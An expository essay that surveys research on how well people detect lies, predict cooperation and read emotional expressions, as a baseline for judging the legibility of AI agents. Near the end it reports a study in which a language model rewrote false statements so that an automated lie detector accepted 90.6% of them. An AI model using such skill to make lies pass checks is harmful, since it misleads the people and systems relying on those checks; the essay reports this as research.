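# How well people can read one another, as a baseline for the transparency of AI agents

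## What it means for people to be legible to one another

People judge what others think, feel and intend from their speech, faces, displays of emotion, sacrifices and reputation. They also predict each other's behavior from roles and incentives, which requires no insight into the other person's mind. Psychologists have measured how often such judgments are correct, and economists have designed games in which players lose money when they misjudge each other. Philosophers are interested in how legibility affects cooperation, since two people who could see each other's intentions might safely make bargains that strangers could not.

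Reading another person can involve several different questions. Suppose Ben, who joined the office last month, looks uncomfortable as he asks his colleague Anna to lend him $500 until payday because his car has broken down. Anna might wonder whether the story is true, what Ben is feeling, and whether he intends to repay her, but she most needs to know whether he will. Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily settle the others. Ben might have invented the story to hide a gambling debt and still repay her on time. He might be honest and intend to repay her, but lose his job before payday. He might look uncomfortable because he is lying or because he is embarrassed to ask.

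Researchers check these judgments against different evidence, depending on what is being judged. In a lie-detection experiment, they know which statements are false. For feelings, they rely mostly on the other person's own report. Intentions leave no independent record either, so researchers usually check them against what the person goes on to do. They can check predictions of behaviour by observing it, but they do this less than one might expect. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, complain that personality research mostly counts a judgment as accurate when it agrees with the target's self-rating or with other judges, and rarely compares predictions with actual behaviour. They add that the targets in much of this work had little reason to mislead anyone, whereas Ben has $500 at stake.

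### Legibility and transparency, cues and signals

Legibility is how accurately one party can infer another's intentions, beliefs or future conduct from what it can observe. Transparency is how much of what drives a party's conduct is open to view. Either can be high while the other is low. Suppose Ben owes Anna $500. He could give her three years of bank statements and the password to his email, but she would learn very little if she had neither the time nor the training to make sense of them. If his employer instead arranged to deduct the $500 from his next pay and send it to her, she could predict the repayment almost perfectly without learning anything new about his character.

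Anything Anna learns comes from things she can observe, and it matters why those things are there. A cue is any observable feature that carries information, whether or not it exists to do so. A signal is an act or feature that exists because of its effect on those who observe it. The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper, whose definition appears in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, require that a signal evolved because of that effect and works because the receiver's response evolved too. (In people, learning and culture can play the role that genes play in other animals.) An injured deer's limp is a cue that benefits the wolf but not the deer. Cartmill compares a pigeon's limp with the broken-wing display that some birds use to lead predators away from their nests. The two might look much the same to a predator, but only the display is a signal, and it is a false one.

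Cartmill compares this with the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the expression a person gives and the expression a person gives off. Ben gives Anna a story about a car, and he gives off discomfort, unless he is faking it. Judges who rely on a cue can do well for a long time, then do badly once the people they judge learn which cue they use. Deception has limits too. For example, the harmless scarlet kingsnake benefits from looking like the venomous coral snake only while coral snakes are common enough that predators do well to avoid anything with those stripes.

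### The two games

Most of the evidence on whether people can foresee cooperation comes from variants of two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, with no way to bind each other beforehand. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had students play it for these sums:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
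|---|---|---|
| **Anna cooperates** | $2 each | Anna $0, Ben $3 |
| **Anna defects** | Anna $3, Ben $0 | $1 each |

If Ben cooperates, Anna gets $3 by defecting and $2 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Either way, she gets a dollar more by defecting. The same is true for Ben, so if both choose whatever earns them more, they end up with $1 each when they could have had $2 each by cooperating. Any payoffs ranked in the same order produce the dilemma.

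Reading Ben correctly does not by itself give Anna a reason to cooperate, because she does better by defecting whether he cooperates or defects. Legibility matters when she can act on it in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) covers an optional version in which either player can decline to play, for a payoff between the $1 of mutual defection and the $2 of mutual cooperation. In that version, a good reader can refuse to play with defectors. Legibility also matters if Ben can read Anna and makes his own choice depend on what he sees.

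The trust game is closer to the loan, because the players move in turn. In a common version, each starts with $10. The sender passes any part of hers to the receiver, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to send back. If Anna sends all $10, Ben holds $40, and by returning $20 he leaves them both with twice what they started with. But he can keep all $40. A sender who expects that will send nothing, and both end with $10. David Hume described the same problem in the eighteenth century, with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each leaves the other to harvest alone, because neither can count on the other's gratitude.

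In a trust game, researchers treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness. Both measures depend on the set-up as well as the people. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. The amount sent depended on whether payment was random and whether the partner was simulated, and trustworthiness depended on the size of the experimenter's multiplier. A judge who tries to predict what Ben will return is therefore predicting his behavior in a particular game, and may learn less than she hopes about Ben in general.

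### Opaque, translucent and transparent players

Game theorists usually assume that players are opaque, meaning that others learn nothing about a player's disposition before they act. If a player is transparent, others learn everything about it. The philosopher David Gauthier brought transparency into discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody thinks that humans are fully transparent. But people often predict each other successfully, which suggests that they are at least translucent, meaning that others learn something about their dispositions. Firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, since they often have to deliberate in public before they act.

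*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) represents translucency as a probability, α. A player who intends to cooperate believes that if she switches to defection, the other player will, with probability α, notice and defect in return. The standard theory of opaque players is the case where α is zero. When α is high enough, cooperating is the better choice even for someone who cares only about money.

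Their α is a belief about being read, and people tend to overestimate how readable they are. Capraro and Halpern cite experiments by Thomas Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how detectable their lies were, and people thought their disgust showed more than it did. This is part of their explanation for why anonymous players cooperate at computers, where they can't see each other's faces. On their account, people bring to the laboratory a habit of feeling visible that they formed in daily life. If that is right, cooperation in such games is poor evidence that people can read each other, because a false belief in one's own translucency would produce it too.

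Full transparency would not always let people predict one another either. Suppose two players can see each other's plans completely, and each plans to do whatever the other does. Both could cooperate or both could defect, and nothing in the plans determines which. If one plans to copy the other and the other plans to do the opposite, no outcome fits both plans. People may also fail to act on intentions they have revealed. Ben may show Anna a sincere intention on Monday, but if he will gain by dropping it on Friday, she has reason to doubt that he will carry it out. A clearer view of Monday's intention does not address that problem, but a commitment device does. A commitment device is anything that binds a party in advance to a course it would later be tempted to abandon.

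These distinctions bear on the now common comparison between AI agents that can read each other's code and humans who are closed to one another. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes that programs can be fully transparent to one another "in a way humans cannot", and can therefore cooperate where classical game theory predicts defection. Humans, he says, have only partial access to each other's intentions, through tone of voice, body language and facial expression, and compensate with more laborious devices such as contracts, treaties and audits. The argument depends heavily on how partial that access is. If people do barely better than guessing, an agent could be quite hard to read and still be more legible than a person. In settings where people do well, an agent would have to be easier to read to match them. Levine also points out that the engineers who build current AI systems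 often cannot understand how those systems think, except by reading the text the systems produce as they reason. Open code makes an agent transparent, but whether it also makes the agent legible has to be measured, on the same scales used for people.

### How researchers score accuracy

The simplest measure of how well people read one another is the percentage of their judgments that are correct. There are more than 200 published studies of lie detection, according to the National Communication Association, and in the typical one people read or watch a series of statements and judge which are honest. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled the results of 24,483 judges, who were right 54% of the time, on 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. When half the statements are lies, judges who can't tell them from truths average 50%, however often they believe people. Someone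 who believes every statement, for example, scores 50% by being right about all the truths.

That convenience disappears when the two kinds are not equally common. Chance accuracy is the score a judge would get with no information about the individual, given the base rate (how common the thing is in the population) and the judge's own habits of guessing. If a share *p* of players cooperate and the judge predicts cooperation in a share *q* of cases, chance accuracy is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Take an invented group of 400 players, of whom 300, or 75%, cooperate, and three judges who try to pick them out:

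| Judge | Right about cooperators | Right about defectors | Percentage correct | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts cooperation | 300 of 300 | 0 of 100 | 75% | 75% |
| Predicts it three times in four, at random | 225 of 300 | 25 of 100 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Predicts it three times in four, with some skill | 240 of 300 | 40 of 100 | 70% | 62.5% |

The judge with the highest percentage score knows nothing about any individual. The skilled judge scores five points lower but is the only one of the three who could help Anna choose between two possible partners.

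In one study by Sparks and colleagues, players who already knew each other predicted each other's choices correctly 70% of the time, which was below the chance accuracy of 74.5%. Base rates can vary a lot between groups playing the same game. Frank and colleagues found that 25.9% of students who were not studying economics defected when the rules let players make promises, while 71.8% of economics majors defected when they could not make promises. Someone who always predicted cooperation would have been right about 74% of the time with the first group and 28% with the second, with no change in skill.

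The odds ratio avoids this problem. The skilled judge in the table predicted cooperation for 240 cooperators and defection for 60, which is odds of 4 to 1. For defectors, the judge predicted cooperation for 60 and defection for 40, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Dividing 4 by 1.5 gives an odds ratio of about 2.7. A ratio of 1 means that the predictions are unrelated to what people did. The ratio stays the same in a group with a different share of defectors, as long as the judge spots each kind of player as well as before.

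Correlation, written *r*, suits cases where both the judgment and the outcome come in degrees, such as a rating of Ben's trustworthiness and the sum he returns. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Small values are easier to picture as a difference between two groups. Suppose Anna judges 200 borrowers, half of whom will repay, and sorts them into a more trustworthy hundred and a less trustworthy hundred. If her sorting correlates with repayment at 0.14, 57 of the first hundred will repay and 43 of the second, compared with 50 of each if the correlation were 0.

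The last measure, *d*, is the gap between two groups' averages in units of the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread within a group. Suppose judges rate truths and lies for honesty, and both sets of ratings follow bell curves of the same width. With a *d* of 0.40, a random truth will be rated more honest than a random lie about 61% of the time, where 50% is chance. By the usual conversions, a *d* of 0.40 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.20 and an odds ratio of about 2.

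Bond and DePaulo report a *d* of roughly 0.40 for lie detection, which would mean that a random truth looks more honest than a random lie about 61% of the time. That probably overstates their judges' accuracy. They measured the gap between truths and lies against the variation in accuracy from judge to judge, and a judge's average over many statements varies less than single ratings do, so the gap looks larger in those units. Their judges correctly identified 61% of truths and 47% of lies. If ratings are normally distributed, those rates imply a *d* of about 0.2, and a random truth would look more honest than a random lie about 56% of the time.

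## How well people tell lies from truths

Ben's story about his car is either true or false, which makes it easier to study than his feelings or intentions. The earliest study of judging lies that Bond and DePaulo found dates from 1941, and by 2005 they had collected 206 documents on the subject.

### The standard experiment

Researchers film people lying or telling the truth, perhaps about a friend or about whether they cheated on a test. People who don't know the speakers then watch the clips and decide on the spot whether each statement is a truth or a lie. The typical study had 41 judges, and each judge watched 16 people speak for about 52 seconds apiece. Usually half the statements were lies.

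The average score of 54% is very stable. Among 292 groups of judges, scores ranged from 31% to 73%, but they varied that much only in small tests. When 161 people made more than 10,000 judgments, they got 54.3% right. Changing the conditions moves the score by a few points at most. Judges who saw video without sound got 50.5% right, close to guessing, while those who could also hear the speaker got 54%. Judges who had seen the speaker before scored 56%, against 52% for those who hadn't. Unprepared lies were slightly easier to spot than prepared ones.

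Professionals are no better than other people at telling lies from truths. Bond and DePaulo's data include 2,842 police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and others whose work exposes them to lies. In 19 studies where experts and ordinary people judged the same statements, the experts scored slightly lower, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Across the wider literature, experts were more suspicious and judged 52% of statements to be true, compared with 56% for other judges.

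People also tend to overestimate their ability to detect lies. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) found this in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, where 373 people judged written accounts of operations, car accidents and missed deadlines. Feeling sure that someone is lying is therefore not much of a reason to believe it.

A common criticism of these experiments is that the lies don't matter to anyone, and that someone with a lot to lose might give more away. The evidence on this is mixed. When experimenters gave only some speakers a reason to want to be believed, judges were slightly more accurate about those speakers (a *d* of 0.17). But accuracy is no higher overall in studies with motivated speakers than in studies without them. Motivation does reliably make people look more dishonest, whether or not they are lying. Judges who saw silent video believed 54%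 of the unmotivated speakers and 47% of the motivated ones. Ben has $500 at stake, so he may look shifty even if he is telling the truth.

Bond and DePaulo take more seriously the objection that experimenters hide the speaker's motives, rule out any later checking, and make everyone lie, including people who would normally refuse. Outside the laboratory, Anna might know that Ben gambles, or hear next week from a colleague who saw his car in the car park. The 54% figure measures how much people can tell from a stranger's words and manner alone, so it is a poor estimate of how often lies come to light.

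### Why accuracy is so low

People may fail to catch lies because they look for the wrong things or because there is very little to find. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, tested these explanations against each other with the lens model, a framework from the psychologist Brunswik. In this model, a judge can't observe a lie directly, only cues such as a hesitant manner or a lack of eye contact. Researchers measure how strongly each cue correlates with actual lying and with judges' verdicts. If judges relied on the wrong cues, the two sets of correlations wouldn't match.

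The cues people use to judge whether someone is lying correspond fairly well to the cues that actually accompany lying. Across cues, the correlation between the two sets was 0.59 in one analysis and 0.72 in another. People tended to call speakers liars when they seemed incompetent (*r* = 0.59) or ambivalent (*r* = 0.49). Eye contact had only a weak effect on their verdicts (*r* = −0.15), although people say they rely on it. Weak cues therefore explain poor lie detection better than reliance on the wrong cues does, because even the right cues hardly differ between liars and honest people.

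Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, cite a meta-analysis of 88 cues to deception with a median effect size (*d*) of 0.10, which means that liars and truth tellers overlap by 96% on the median cue. The communication researcher Timothy Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, examined the cues in the same meta-analysis that researchers had studied at least ten times. The strongest was the number of details in a statement, with a *d* of 0.30. Eye contact had a *d* of 0.01 over 32 studies, and smiling had a *d* of 0.00 over 27.

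The cues also look weaker as evidence accumulates. Liars' voices tend to be higher, and a 1981 meta-analysis estimated a very large effect size of 2.26 for that difference. By 2003 the estimate was 0.21, and a later, smaller review found 0.18. Even these figures may be too high. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) describes simulations in which a slight bias toward publishing positive results was enough to produce a literature like the real one, even if people could not use any cue to spot a lie.

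Within a single study, though, cues often work well. Hartwig and Bond later pooled 144 statistical predictions and found that the cues in the average study could sort lies from truths 68% of the time. Levine attributes this to overfitting. The software picks the weights that best separate the liars and truth tellers in that study, and the same weights then fail on the next set of people. He and his colleagues ran into this problem when they trained one group of judges to use four cues that earlier research supported and another group to use four useless ones. The group trained on the supported cues did worse than both the other group and judges with no training. When the researchers coded the recordings, they found that three of the four supported cues pointed the wrong way, and that the two speakers differed from each other far more than either speaker's lies differed from their truths.

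Levine has another explanation for why the average is 54% and not 50%, which he calls "a few transparent liars". In *Deception and Deception Detection*, he argues that a small share of people usually give themselves away when they lie, while most people lie well. If judges were always right about 8 people in every 100 and guessed about the other 92, they would be right about 54 of the 100 (8 + 46). Levine also argues that people differ a lot in how honest they seem, and that for most people this is unrelated to how honest they are, so judges believe liars who seem honest and doubt truthful people who don't.

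The 54% average can't establish this by itself, since judges who were slightly better than chance about everybody would score the same. If Levine is right, a few people are easy to read and most are not, rather than everyone being slightly readable. Anna then probably can't read Ben, though there is a small chance that he is easy to read, and getting better at reading people would change little.

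### Truth bias and the share of lies

Judges in these experiments call about 56% of statements true, though only half of them are. This truth bias makes people more accurate on truths than on lies, which Levine calls the veracity effect. He thinks the laboratory shows only part of the bias. According to his truth-default theory, people normally believe a statement without considering whether it is honest, and start to consider it only when something makes them suspicious, such as a contradiction, a warning from someone else or an obvious motive to lie. He considers this a sensible default, because most communication is honest and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. It also leaves people open to occasional deception.

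Because judges do better on truths, their overall score depends on how many truths they hear. Hee Sun Park and Levine put this in a formula:

accuracy = (share of lies × hit rate on lies) + (share of truths × hit rate on truths)

At Bond and DePaulo's rates, judges correctly identify 47% of lies and 61% of truths. Their overall accuracy is therefore 0.5 × 47 + 0.5 × 61 = 54% when half the statements are lies, and 0.1 × 47 + 0.9 × 61 = 59.6% when one in ten is a lie. The table compares these scores with chance accuracy and shows how often a judge who calls a statement a lie would be right.

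| Share of lies | Accuracy | Chance accuracy | "Lie" verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 60% | 58% | 12% |
| 5 in 10 | 54% | 50% | 55% |
| 9 in 10 | 48% | 47% | 92% |

So the judges score higher in a mostly honest world, but not because they read people better. Their margin over chance falls from 4 points to about 1.4, and someone who believed everything would score 90%. The last column is more worrying for Ben. If one borrower in ten lies about the reason for a loan, and Anna decides from Ben's manner that he is lying, there is an 88% chance that he is telling the truth.

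Bond and DePaulo point out that estimates like these assume people are equally suspicious everywhere. But people have some idea of where lies are common, and may trust a used-car salesman less than a librarian. Liars also have a sense of this and can choose the settings where people trust them most. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reexamines Bond and DePaulo's data using truth-default theory and considers the effects of the 50–50 mix of lies and truths that researchers used for 343 of the 384 groups of judges. Lies are much rarer in ordinary conversation.

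### Judging by detail

The strongest evidence that people can do better comes from Verschuere and colleagues, who reasoned that if most cues are useless, judges should use only the best. In their first studies, students wrote accounts of what they had been doing on campus. Some told the truth, and others hid that they had just carried out a mock theft of an exam. One group of judges rated how truthful each account was, on a scale from −100 to 100, and another rated only how detailed it was. Truthfulness ratings averaged 27 for honest accounts and 25 for false ones, which is no real difference. Detail ratings averaged 37 for honest accounts and 15 for false ones.

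The effect held when judges were told that the aim was to catch liars, but it depended on the cue. Judges who rated how much speakers looked away could hardly separate liars from truth tellers. In two studies where each judge had to call every statement a lie or a truth, those who used detail alone were right 59% and 66% of the time, compared with 54% and 59% for those who combined detail with other cues. In a live test, four interviewers questioned 44 people, scored their answers for detail from 0 to 10, and believed anyone who scored six or more. They were right about 91% of the truth tellers and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall.

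These results are impressive, but accuracy may be lower in other settings. The scores of 65–70% in two of the written studies come from averaging many judges' ratings of each statement, so they measure the accuracy of a group, not of one person in Anna's position. The honest statements were also unusually rich in detail compared with the false ones. Trained coders found a difference of *d* = 0.69 for verifiable details in one set and 0.96 for all details in another, while the average across earlier research was 0.30. The liars were following instructions and had no reason to expect that anyone would judge them on detail. Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge that liars with more at stake might add detail to their stories. They also limit their claim to accounts of past events where honest people are willing and able to give specifics.

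Brennen and Magnussen raise another problem with experiments of this type. A judge who reads a dozen statements learns what counts as detailed in that set, while someone who hears a single story has nothing to compare it with. They also find scores of around 70% unimpressive, using criterion-based content analysis as an example. In this method, trained assessors check a statement for signs of real experience, such as odd specifics or unexpected complications. Even on an optimistic estimate of how well the method works, a threshold that catches 95% of lies would misclassify 75% of true statements as lies. A threshold that misclassifies only 1% of true statements would catch fewer than 9% of lies.

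Knowing which cues are valid helps even less. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 people what they believed about 17 features of speech, then had them judge short accounts of accidents, crimes and losses. About 35% thought that liars give less detail and 37% thought that they give more. On average, participants were right about 5.5 of the 17 features. Those who knew more gave slightly higher credibility ratings to true stories (*r* = 0.14), but their ratings of false ones were no better (*r* = 0.01). Overall, participants recognized 59% of the truths and 38% of the lies, which averages out just below chance. It made no difference whether they watched a video, heard the sound or read a transcript. A judge told to rate only detail may therefore do better than someone who knows that detail matters but weighs it against everything else.

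### Asking questions and checking facts

Hartwig and Bond concluded that the way to improve lie detection is to make liars and truth tellers behave more differently, which an interviewer can try to do. Questioning alone isn't enough. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which people who watch a speaker answer questions believe the speaker more but judge no more accurately. The choice of questions matters. In *Deception detection and question effects* (2023), Levine showed interviews with Americans to 81 South Korean students. Their accuracy ranged from about 30%, well below chance, to 65%, depending on the questions the interviewer had asked. The students were judging in a foreign language, so the differences probably came from the answers rather than from sensitivity to American manners.

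Interviewers can also try to make lying harder by asking unexpected questions, making the interview more mentally demanding or pressing the speaker to say more. Verschuere and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found 60% accuracy with this approach, or 55% after correcting for the tendency to publish successes. The corrected figure is hardly better than accuracy in the standard experiment.

The best-supported method, the strategic use of evidence, depends least on reading people. An interviewer who already knows some facts lets the person give a full account, then reveals the facts gradually. A guilty person who doesn't know what the interviewer knows tends to contradict the evidence. If Anna has heard from the garage that nobody brought in Ben's car, she might ask him how the repair is going before she mentions the call. Brennen and Magnussen list effect sizes of 1.06 and 1.72 from two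 meta-analyses of the technique, compared with 0.49 for judging a statement by how many verifiable details it contains. Most of the experiments staged mock crimes, and several used real police interviewers. Innocent people contradicted the evidence too, so a contradiction justifies further investigation but doesn't prove guilt. The larger limit is that the interviewer must already have evidence, so the method can't be used to screen crowds.

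People catch lies in ordinary life in much the same way. When researchers asked how they had discovered a lie, people rarely mentioned the liar's behavior at the time. They usually said that it took days, weeks or months, and that they learned of the lie from physical evidence, a confession or another person. Reading Ben this way depends more on records and witnesses than on his face.

### AI systems as judges of human lies

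General-purpose language models so far haven't done much better than people with the same material, as they might if the limit were human attention or prejudice. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model that is now old. It did best on people talking about their friends, with 57.7% correct, and called 72% of those statements true. When it judged people interviewed about cheating, it instead called more than three-quarters of them liars. In one study, according to *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), the model was right about 85.8% of the lies and 19.5% of the truths. On a set of interviews where human judges score over 70%, its accuracy fell to 15.9% with lies at a realistic rate. The Park-Levine formula explains how accuracy can be that low, since a judge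 who calls most people liars will usually be wrong if most people are honest.

Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on transcripts and written statements from five earlier studies. Before each judgment, a model could look up passages from the main works on one of seven theories of deception. Across 39,200 judgments, the models scored 54.5% with the theories and 54.6% without. The theories did change how often the models called statements true, from 88% with truth-default theory to 32% with the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details that others can check. The models read only text, so they may have missed cues in speakers' voices, although Bond and DePaulo found that people do about as well from transcripts as from recordings. None of the four was among the strongest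 models by late 2026, and Markowitz and Levine expect that better matching of theories to statements could help.

Programs trained specifically on labeled lies and truths do better. Loconte and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such programs judged interview transcripts with 69% to 77% accuracy, while lay judges got 55% and experts 59%. Reported scores for these programs range from 60% to 90%, and they often do badly on a new kind of statement, the same weakness Levine found in the studies of human cues.

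People don't make good use of these programs either. Loconte and colleagues showed participants verdicts from an invented AI system, and led some to expect 54% accuracy and others 89%. Participants followed the more accurate system more closely. But the more confident the system was, the further they moved from its verdict, especially when the verdict was "lie". Their changes made its judgments worse or left them no better. The researchers attribute this partly to overconfidence, and suggest that people also dislike calling someone a liar because false accusations have social costs. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants could choose whether to consult a lie-detection algorithm. Few did, but unlike Loconte's participants, those few almost always followed it, whether it called a statement true or false.

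Language models can also help liars. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and a language model each rewrote false statements so that an automated judge would take them for true. The model succeeded with 90.6% of the lies, a higher rate than the people achieved. The judge was a program with a truth bias of its own, so this figure doesn't show how well the rewritten lies would fool a person. The result still suggests a problem for anyone who judges written statements by their detail, since a model can easily supply plausible detail. Ben could ask one to add a mechanic's name and a quote for a new alternator, so Anna would do better to phone the garage.

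## What emotional expressions reveal, and whether reading them depends on shared culture

People who watched silent video of liars did little better than guessing, but a face might still show what someone feels. Anna can learn Ben's feelings from his face only if those feelings produce the expression, and only if other states of mind produce it less often. Psychologists have mostly studied whether observers agree about what an expression means, which is easier. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because they might all share the same mistake. For example, people in many cultures identify the standard surprised face as surprise. Yet *What the Theory of Affective Pragmatics Does and Doesn't Do* (Fischer and Sauter, 2017) describes eight studies in which people reliably felt surprised but only 11% visibly showed it, mostly by raising their eyebrows.

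### How often a feeling produces the expected face

Researchers test what expressions reveal by exposing people to something that should stir an emotion, filming their faces and asking what they felt. Trained coders then note which muscles moved, using a catalogue called the Facial Action Coding System (FACS). FACS describes only movements, so a coder can record a scowl without deciding that the person is angry.

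*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence on whether people make the predicted face when they feel anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. It cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the predicted face appeared in about 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% for single emotions. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) found an average of 13% when counting only full expressions and 23% when also counting partial ones. The intensity of a feeling and the intensity of the matching expression correlated at 0.30, and the link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. The paper concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces.

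*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It argues that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects in personality and social psychology. It also objects that Durán and Fernández-Dols left some studies, such as those of amusement, out of their main analyses, and that including them would have strengthened the association.

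The two sides are mostly applying different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is large for psychology and well above the link between lying and the median cue to deception, where a *d* of 0.10 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05. But if Anna used people's expressions to sort them into halves with stronger and weaker feelings, she would misplace roughly a third of them. The essay *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* points out that a correlation above zero and below one refutes both extreme positions, which lets each side claim it was right.

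How much Anna learns from a facial expression also depends on how often people make it without feeling the matching emotion. Suppose she offers Ben $200 instead of $500 and thinks there is a 20% chance he is angry, and that 22% of angry people scowl. If only 5% of people who aren't angry scowl, a scowl from Ben should raise her estimate to 52%. If 20% of them scowl, it should rise only to 22%. If Ben doesn't scowl, her estimate should barely change in either case, since most angry people don't scowl. Barrett and colleagues could not estimate how often people scowl when they aren't angry, because most published studies don't report it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett notes that people also scowl when they are concentrating.

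Some of the weakness may come from the studies' methods. Researchers have no objective test for whether someone is angry (skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same in anger), so they rely on what participants say they felt. Laboratories may also fail to provoke fear or anger strong enough to show on a face. Field studies have given similar results, though. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth. Many psychologists have taken this smile as the mark of real happiness.

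### Expressions as readouts and expressions as tools

The psychologist Paul Ekman holds that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, which all humans share and make automatically when they feel the emotion and don't disguise it. On this view, an undisguised expression reveals what a person feels. When people don't show an emotion they feel, Ekman usually attributes this to display rules, the norms people learn about what to show in company.

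In a famous experiment, American and Japanese participants made similar faces when they watched a disgusting film alone, but different ones when someone else was present. Ekman concluded that display rules had masked the same underlying response. The psychologist James Russell disputes this in *Debate* (Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues, 2015), a written exchange among the main camps. He objects that nobody had specified a Japanese display rule beforehand, and that the only evidence for one was the absence of the predicted face. A theory that can explain away every missing expression is hard to test.

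Studies have found that people who were born blind spontaneously move their faces much as sighted people do, so they can't have copied the movements by sight. But Barrett and colleagues found that blind people made the predicted expressions as unreliably as everyone else. That fits an inherited repertoire of movements better than a fixed link between each feeling and one facial expression.

Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who defend a revised version of the theory, accept that correlations between specific facial movements and reported feelings are only about 0.25 to 0.40. They argue that researchers should look at the whole body over time. An expression of pride, for example, needs a raised head and expanded posture as well as a smile, and people can convey gratitude by touch but not by face or voice. They expect combined signals to be more reliable than faces alone, which would help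 Anna, who sees and hears all of Ben.

Alan Fridlund and Carlos Crivelli reject altogether the idea that facial expressions are a readout of emotion. In their behavioral ecology view, a facial display is a tool for influencing other people, and a smile promotes friendly contact whether or not the smiler is happy. Some of their best evidence comes from the judo fighters, because interacting with an audience predicted their smiles better than their happiness did. Olympic medalists smiled while they faced the crowd on the podium, but not while they waited behind the podium, when they were presumably just as happy. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* reexamines the studies behind the idea that Duchenne smiles mark real happiness, and finds none that clearly supports treating them only as a sign of felt emotion.

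An old objection to this view is that an animal gives away an advantage by announcing its intentions. Fridlund replies that a display does not commit anyone to a fixed plan. A threatening face means that an attack may follow if the other party doesn't back down, and both may prefer that warning to a fight. It is harder to explain why someone grimaces at a film when alone. Fridlund has suggested that people alone still have an imagined audience. Fischer and Sauter find it simpler to say that such a face isn't communicating anything. Some expressions also help the person who makes them. Widening the eyes in fear, for example, takes in more visual information. Russell guesses that the "fear face" comes from searching for a way out. In one experiment, people frightened by a horror film, but with nothing to escape from, rarely made it.

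The philosopher Andrea Scarantino takes a middle position in *Twelve Questions for the Theory of Affective Pragmatics* (2017), arguing that the variety of meanings a face can have doesn't show that it never expresses emotion. Crying may accompany grief at a funeral and joy at a football match, and an observer who knows the setting can often tell which. This seems the most reasonable reading of the data, although it means that much of the information comes from the setting rather than the face.

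The dispute affects what Anna can learn from Ben's expression. If it is a readout, she learns something about his feelings that he may not have meant to reveal, but nothing about the loan. If it is a tool, it bears more directly on what he wants from her, but he has reasons to shape it. Küster, in *Hidden Tears and Scrambled Joy*, argues that evolution would have selected against people whose faces revealed everything, because rivals could exploit them. Feeling and expression would then be loosely linked partly because people are good at controlling what they show, and observers could not overcome this with training. He thinks the exceptions are cases where both parties gain from clarity, above all infants and their caregivers. Barrett and colleagues find that babies' faces reliably signal distress, though not specific emotions such as anger. Adults sometimes have reasons to be clear as well,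 but whether a hard-to-fake emotion could make a promise believable is a separate question.

### How recognition tests exaggerate agreement

In the usual test of whether people agree about expressions, participants see a photograph of a face and choose from a short list of emotion words. Elfenbein and Ambady's 2002 meta-analysis covered 87 such studies, with more than 22,000 participants from over 20 cultures. When the person in the photograph came from the participant's own culture, agreement with the expected label ranged from 72% for fear to 93% for happiness. For faces from other cultures, it ranged from 58% for fear to 88% for happiness. Averaged over the six emotions, agreement was about 79% within cultures and 68% across them. Psychologists call this gap the in-group advantage.

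The test makes these high scores easy to get. Only one of the six emotions is clearly pleasant, so anyone who can tell pleasant from unpleasant will get happiness right every time. If they guess among the other five, they will average 33% across all six, twice what they would get by guessing every time. Participants also see the same faces and words repeatedly, and can rule out words they have already used. Some tests give people a story about anger and ask them to choose between a scowl and a smile, a choice they could get right without knowing what a scowl means.

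Agreement falls when participants have to supply their own words. In a study that Barrett and colleagues describe, people in several countries labeled 35 facial configurations in their own languages. For the faces closest to the six standard expressions, the expected label or a synonym made up 25% to 49% of the answers. Researchers usually look for agreement of 70% to 90% before calling an expression universal. The study also linked 17 configurations to happiness and five to anger.

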